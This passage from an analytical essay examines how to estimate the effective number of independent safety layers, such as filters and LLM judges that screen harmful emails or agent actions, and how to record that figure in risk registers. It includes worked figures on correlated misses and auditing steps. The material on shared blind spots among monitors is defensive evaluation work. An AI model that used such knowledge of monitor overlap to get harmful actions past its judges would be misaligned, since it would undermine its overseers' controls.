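Defenders of effective numbers can accept these problems and still argue that the usual alternative, counting layers as if they were independent, is much worse. In the chemical company's test, 12 of 1,000 emails got past four layers. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate is about 0.6% to 2.1%, which puts n_mult between 1.7 and 2.2. That estimate is imprecise, but even 2.2 is far below four, and it corresponds to a joint miss rate about 60 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

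Disproving independence also takes far fewer cases than supporting it. If the company's true joint miss rate is 1.2%, a test of 250 emails has a 95% chance of finding at least one joint miss. Four independent layers would produce a joint miss in such a test only 2.5% of the time. The company would need 30,000 emails with no joint miss to support the claim that it has four independent layers.

The estimate can be precise when errors are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges were wrong on about a third of 1,000 questions, and the 95% interval for the effective number of votes was 2.07 to 2.31. That interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for a change of dataset or panel.

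There is also some evidence that overlap is more stable than accuracy. When Yang repeated his test on the same actions with fixed versions, the individual miss rates changed considerably, but the effective numbers for pairs of judges hardly changed. The reply is therefore a convincing reason to stop multiplying miss rates for similar judges, but it doesn't justify crediting a stack with independence that nobody has measured.

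### When an estimate should expire

An estimate describes particular layers on particular cases, and the company should stop relying on it when either changes. In practice, it should expire in any of these situations:

- The company changes a layer's model, instructions, threshold or term list.
- The company replaces the model that the layers protect, or adds, removes or reorders layers.
- The response log shows a model that the company did not request.
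- Customers start asking about products or hazards that the test did not cover.
- A new type of attack appears, or outsiders learn what is on the term list.
- The treatment of referrals changes, for example because fewer employees are available to read them.
- Live use produces a joint miss unlike any of the test cases.
- A fixed review date passes.

The fixed date is necessary because the company cannot detect some changes. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that without a reliable way to identify a model, an auditor must either repeat the audit on a schedule or treat every interaction as potentially involving an untested system. They do not say how often to repeat the audit, which probably depends on how often the provider updates its models and how severe the harm would be.

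Between full tests, the company could give its judge the same few hundred emails every week and compare the verdicts. A few changed verdicts wouldn't prove that the model is different, since Yang found that judging actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten changed more than one verdict in ten. A sudden rise above the usual number of changes would be a reason to repeat the full test early.

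Expiry also limits how much data the company can gather for one estimate, because test results from before a change are weak evidence about the stack after it. If the company collected 100 harmful emails a day, it would have 3,000 in a month. It would need 82 years to collect the three million required to show that layers with 1% miss rates have an effective number of three.

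## What a risk register could record

The chemical company's register entry has no place to record that the two filters use the same term list, or that nobody has tested the four layers together. The company could add fields for this, but it would have to design them itself because NIST's register template has none.

### How current guidance treats dependence

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) sets out that template, which has twelve elements, including a description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, the response, the response's cost and the owner. Controls belong in the response description, which is meant to be brief. No element covers failures that several controls share. But organisations may add fields, and they can keep assumptions and other details in a linked "risk detail record" so that the register stays short.

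Quinn and colleagues suggest that a register with one entry for a website outage and another for a help-desk outage may need a third for an outage of both. The chemical company could likewise add an entry for a failure of the mail server that runs both filters.

They also call for likelihood estimates that account for existing and planned controls, and refer readers to IEC 31010, an international standard on techniques for analysing controls, dependencies and interactions. But the template doesn't prompt assessors to explain how they combined the controls. If one assessor multiplied four miss rates and another credited only the best layer, a reader of the register would see two different ratings with no explanation.

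A companion document, NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), deals with dependence between systems. It recommends identifying the resources that critical assets depend on and recording them in a separate register of business impacts. One of its examples is the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, when several moderate failures cascaded into a national emergency. This analysis would reveal the shared mail server, but it could easily overlook two LLM judges that miss the same wording, because neither judge needs the other to run.

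The FAIR Institute promotes Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method of putting numbers on risk. The institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* extends the method to controls. To value a control, an analyst has to establish nine things, including which other controls it depends on and which others address the same risk, but not whether two controls tend to fail together.

The overview's main example shows why this matters. A company has a 10% chance per year of losing $10 million through an attack on a web application, and is considering a firewall. The firewall stops working properly twice a year, for 45 days on average. With F failures a year that last D days each, the chance that a control is working on a given day is

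reliability = (1 − F/365)^D.

This gives 78% for the firewall, so it is out of order 22% of the time. Multiplying 10% by 22% gives 2.2%, which matches the overview's result of about 2%. The FAIR Institute therefore values the firewall at $800,000 a year, though it stresses that the figures are illustrative.

That multiplication is correct only if the firewall is no more likely to be out of order when the application is vulnerable than at other times. If one team maintains both, it may neglect both in the same busy months. In the worst case, every successful attack happens while the firewall is out of order, so the firewall does not reduce the annual chance of a loss, which stays at 10%. An analyst who has listed what each control depends on could notice the shared team, but would still need a way to include it in the calculation.

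The FAIR model also helps with the simpler error of counting the parts of one layer as separate layers. Some controls are alternatives, so that either one can prevent the loss, while others work only as a chain. To detect an intruder, a company needs a log of activity, someone to review it, and the ability to tell abnormal activity from normal. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, detection works only 73% of the time. A register could list them as three controls, but they make up one layer with a miss rate of 27%.

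Neither NIST's template nor the nine items in the FAIR model include an effective number of layers. Other frameworks and companies' private registers may include one. In 2023, Ee and colleagues called for a detailed catalogue of AI controls, comparable to NIST's list of about 1,000 cybersecurity controls. Such a catalogue could list what each control typically depends on, so that every company wouldn't have to work it out.

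### A worked entry for four judges

Yang's four LLM judges provide enough data to fill in an entry. With referrals to a human counted as misses, GPT-5.5 missed 55 of the 560 harmful actions, Haiku 76, Opus 61 and Sonnet 107. If the judges were independent, their joint miss rate would be

0.098 × 0.136 × 0.109 × 0.191 ≈ 0.00028,

or about 0.03%. At that rate, all four would miss one harmful action in 3,600. They actually missed 19 of the 560, or 3.4%, which is about 120 times the predicted rate.

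The geometric mean of the four miss rates is 12.9%, so

n_mult = ln 0.0339 / ln 0.129 = 1.65.

The floor is ln 0.098 / ln 0.129, or 1.13. It uses GPT-5.5's miss rate because that was the lowest. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate is 2.1% to 5.2%, which gives an interval of 1.44 to 1.90 for n_mult. The n_mult interval leaves out the uncertainty in the judges' individual miss rates.

The table below shows how a risk register could record these results. The fields are the author's proposal and do not come from NIST or the FAIR Institute.

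| Field | Entry for the four judges | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | An AI agent carries out a harmful action, such as deleting a production database | Layers that are independent for one risk may overlap for another |
| Nominal layer count | 4 | Readers need it to see how much the list overcounts |
| Joint miss rate | 3.4% (19 of 560), 95% interval 2.1% to 5.2% | It measures what gets past the whole stack |
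| Best layer alone | 9.8% (55 of 560) | It shows how much the other layers add |
| k_eff | n_mult of 1.65 (1.44 to 1.90), floor 1.13 | Other definitions give other values for the same stack |
| False alarms | At least 18 of 379 harmless actions | A stack that blocks everything has no misses |
| Test cases and attacker | 560 written actions from three collections; nobody adapted them to the layers | The rates may not hold for other cases or for a determined attacker |
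| Shared dependencies | All four are general-purpose chat models, three from one vendor | One change or weakness could affect several layers |
| Referrals to a human | Counted as misses; at least one judge referred 14 of the 19 | The remaining risk depends on what the human does |
| Model versions | Haiku 4.5; Sonnet 5; a mixture of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.5, exact version unknown | A later model may miss different cases |
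| Test date and expiry | Date unknown for GPT-5.5; retest before use | Old results may not describe the current stack |

The register itself needs only the risk scenario, the joint miss rate and the expiry date. The rest can go in the risk detail record, where Quinn and colleagues already include the dates of the last and next assessments.

The false-alarm entry is a minimum because Yang doesn't give a total for all four judges. Haiku alone raised 18 false alarms, and the stack raised at least that many, since any one judge can block an action.

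The referral field matters here because the joint miss rate depends heavily on what the human reviewer does. Of the 19 actions that no judge blocked, at least one judge referred 14 to a human. The joint miss rate would fall to 0.9% if the reviewer stopped all 14, leaving five missed, and would stay at 3.4% if the reviewer approved them all. The register should include the number of referred cases and, once the company has it, the reviewer's record on them.

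Counting referrals as catches also raises n_mult from 1.65 to 1.79. GPT-5.5 alone then misses only eight actions, and the other three judges together stop just three of those. The floor rises to 1.61, and the stack's score on the normalised scale, from complete overlap (0) to independence (1), falls from 0.18 to 0.07. If a register gave only n_mult, without the floor and the referral rule, readers could wrongly conclude that the judges had become more independent. Yang recommends that evaluations of a stack with referrals always report results with and without referrals counted as catches.

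The last two rows would keep this entry out of a working register, because nobody can repeat the test on exactly the same judges. Yang proposes that anyone evaluating a stack record which model answered each call. A company can do this from the first day of testing at almost no cost, but it can't reconstruct the information later.

### An entry without test data

The chemical company hasn't tested its four layers, so it couldn't fill in most of these fields. It should write "not measured" for the joint miss rate and k_eff, attach its dependency table, and enter a range for β, the fraction of a layer's misses that come from a cause shared with all the other layers.

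The company should give a reason for each end of the range. The upper end could be 100%, because the strict reading of the dependency table gives credit for only one of the four layers. The lower end could be 10%, the highest value in the IEC checklist for sensors and actuators. That is a favourable assumption, since Hauge and colleagues suggest higher values for oil and gas equipment, and no one has established a minimum for AI layers.

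The table compares the two ends with the company's original calculation, assuming that each layer misses 10% of harmful emails and that 20 harmful emails arrive each year.

| | Original calculation | β of 10% | β of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss rate | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| n_mult | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful emails that get through | One in 500 years | One in five years | Two a year |

The last row is closest to what the register's likelihood column should contain, because the likelihood of the risk also depends on how many harmful emails arrive. The company can estimate that number from its mail logs, though the estimate will miss harmful emails that nobody noticed.

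A reader could easily mistake a single value, such as the 2% joint miss rate that results from setting β at 20%, for a measurement. The FAIR Institute advises wider ranges when data are poor, because they are more likely to contain the true value, but it warns that a range can be too wide to be useful. A β range of 0% to 100%, for example, would include both the company's original claim of four independent layers and the possibility that three of them add nothing.

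The individual miss rates are guesses too. If each layer might miss anywhere from 5% to 20% of harmful emails, the range for the joint miss rate widens to between 0.5% and 20%. Even a range this wide is useful, because its lowest value is 50 times the 0.01% that the company calculated. The company can already see that its "very low" rating relies on independence that it hasn't shown. It can then fix the shared dependencies listed in its table, test the stack and replace the range with a measured rate.

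### Whether to record one number

The main argument for recording k_eff is that it corrects the count of controls, which people already rely on. A manager who reads "four controls" has no reason to suspect a problem, but would need little explanation to understand "four controls, equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones."

Recording k_eff also lets a large organisation compare entries. NIST advises senior leaders to set assessment methods and scales centrally, so that the organisation can combine registers from different departments. If every department used the same definition of k_eff, even rough estimates would be enough to identify the stacks with a large gap between the listed and effective numbers of layers, and the organisation could investigate those first.

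Effective numbers are not good enough for ranking stacks by safety. When Yang paired his rule layer with Sonnet, n_mult was 2.03 and 14 harmful actions got past both. When he paired it with GPT-5.5, n_mult was lower, at 1.88, but only 10 got through. A buyer who compared the effective numbers would choose the Sonnet pair, which missed more. The difference of four actions could be due to chance, but if it is real, the effective number ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. GPT-5.5 was the more accurate judge, and a layer's accuracy has little effect on n_mult.

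A figure with two decimal places can also suggest more certainty than the data support. n_mult has a statistical interval, and it also varies with the test cases. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet together, Yang found 1.24 on the actions that AgentTrust's developers had used to tune its rules, 1.46 on their later collection and 1.62 on the cloud actions. The intervals overlap, so some of this variation may be chance, but a register with only the combined value of 1.44 would not show the variation at all. The FAIR Institute argues that executives are right to distrust impossibly precise risk figures. For the four judges, "about 1.7, probably between 1.4 and 1.9" would be a better entry than "1.65".

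Critics can also object that k_eff adds little once the register contains the joint miss rate. The company could show the overcount by writing the measured rate, 3.4%, beside the 0.03% expected if the layers were independent. Unlike k_eff, neither percentage needs a floor or a choice between definitions. Yang's scripts calculate the ratio of these two rates for each pair of layers.

That ratio grows rapidly as layers become more accurate, even if their correlation stays the same. The effective number changes much less, so it is easier to compare between stacks of different accuracy, but a manager can learn more about a single stack from the two percentages.

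Targets are the most serious problem. Because n_mult can fall when a layer improves, a team with a bonus tied to it could benefit from not improving a weak filter. A target for the joint miss rate is safer, but people can still manipulate it by choosing easy test cases or blocking so much that harmless customers get no reply. The register's fields for test cases and false alarms make both tactics easier to spot.

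On balance, k_eff is worth recording as a reason to investigate a stack, but not as a measure of its safety. The company should base its risk rating and any target on the joint miss rate, and keep k_eff beside it in the detail record. If there is room for only one, the company should record the joint miss rate.

### Who should check the figure

The company's head of product safety owns this risk, and so is accountable for keeping it within the company's limits. The same person may also choose the test emails, settle disputed labels and decide whether a referral counts as a catch. Each choice can change the result, and an owner who wants to launch a product has a reason to prefer the favourable option. Honest owners can also choose it out of overconfidence. Quinn and colleagues list overconfidence among the common biases in risk assessment, including exaggerated estimates of an organisation's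 ability to handle a threat.

They recommend that a competent assessor evaluate whether controls work, and they assign independent, formal verification to auditors. At the chemical company, the security team would be a poor assessor because it maintains both filters. An internal auditor could check the calculation, and an outside tester could attack the assembled stack. The judge's vendor shouldn't assess its own product, but it may need to help, for example by confirming which model version was running.

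Checking the arithmetic is easy if the company keeps a table with one row for each test email and one column for each layer's verdict. Yang published such a table for his 1,119 actions, along with the scripts that analyse it, so anyone can recount the 19 joint misses. He shares the text of the actions and the judges' prompts only on request, because some of the actions are working attack commands. Readers therefore can't use the public files to check whether a label is right or what a judge saw. The company's auditor needs access to both the text and the prompts to make these checks.

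A layer's results can depend heavily on the information it is given. When Yang tested the DeepSeek judge on the cloud actions, it missed seven harmful ones. When he also gave it the human-written description of each action, it missed none, because the descriptions often revealed the answer. An auditor who saw only the second set of verdicts would wrongly conclude that the judge could catch all the harmful actions without the descriptions.

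Reading the prompt isn't always enough to catch such hints. Yang found that the software running three of his judges had added the titles of his project notes, including the name of the system under study, to their instructions. When he collected the verdicts again without the notes, they changed little, but he had to withdraw his claim that the judges had seen no mention of the study, one of seven conclusions he withdrew during the analysis.

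For the chemical company, a useful check would include these steps:

- Recount the joint misses and recalculate the figures from the table of verdicts.
- Read every email that got past the whole stack, and a sample of those that didn't, to check the labels.
- Inspect the complete input that each layer received.
- Run some of the test emails through the live system and compare the verdicts.
- Add harmful emails that the people who maintain the layers have never seen.

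If the auditor's joint miss rate is clearly higher than the owner's, the register should show the higher figure until the auditor and owner can explain the difference.
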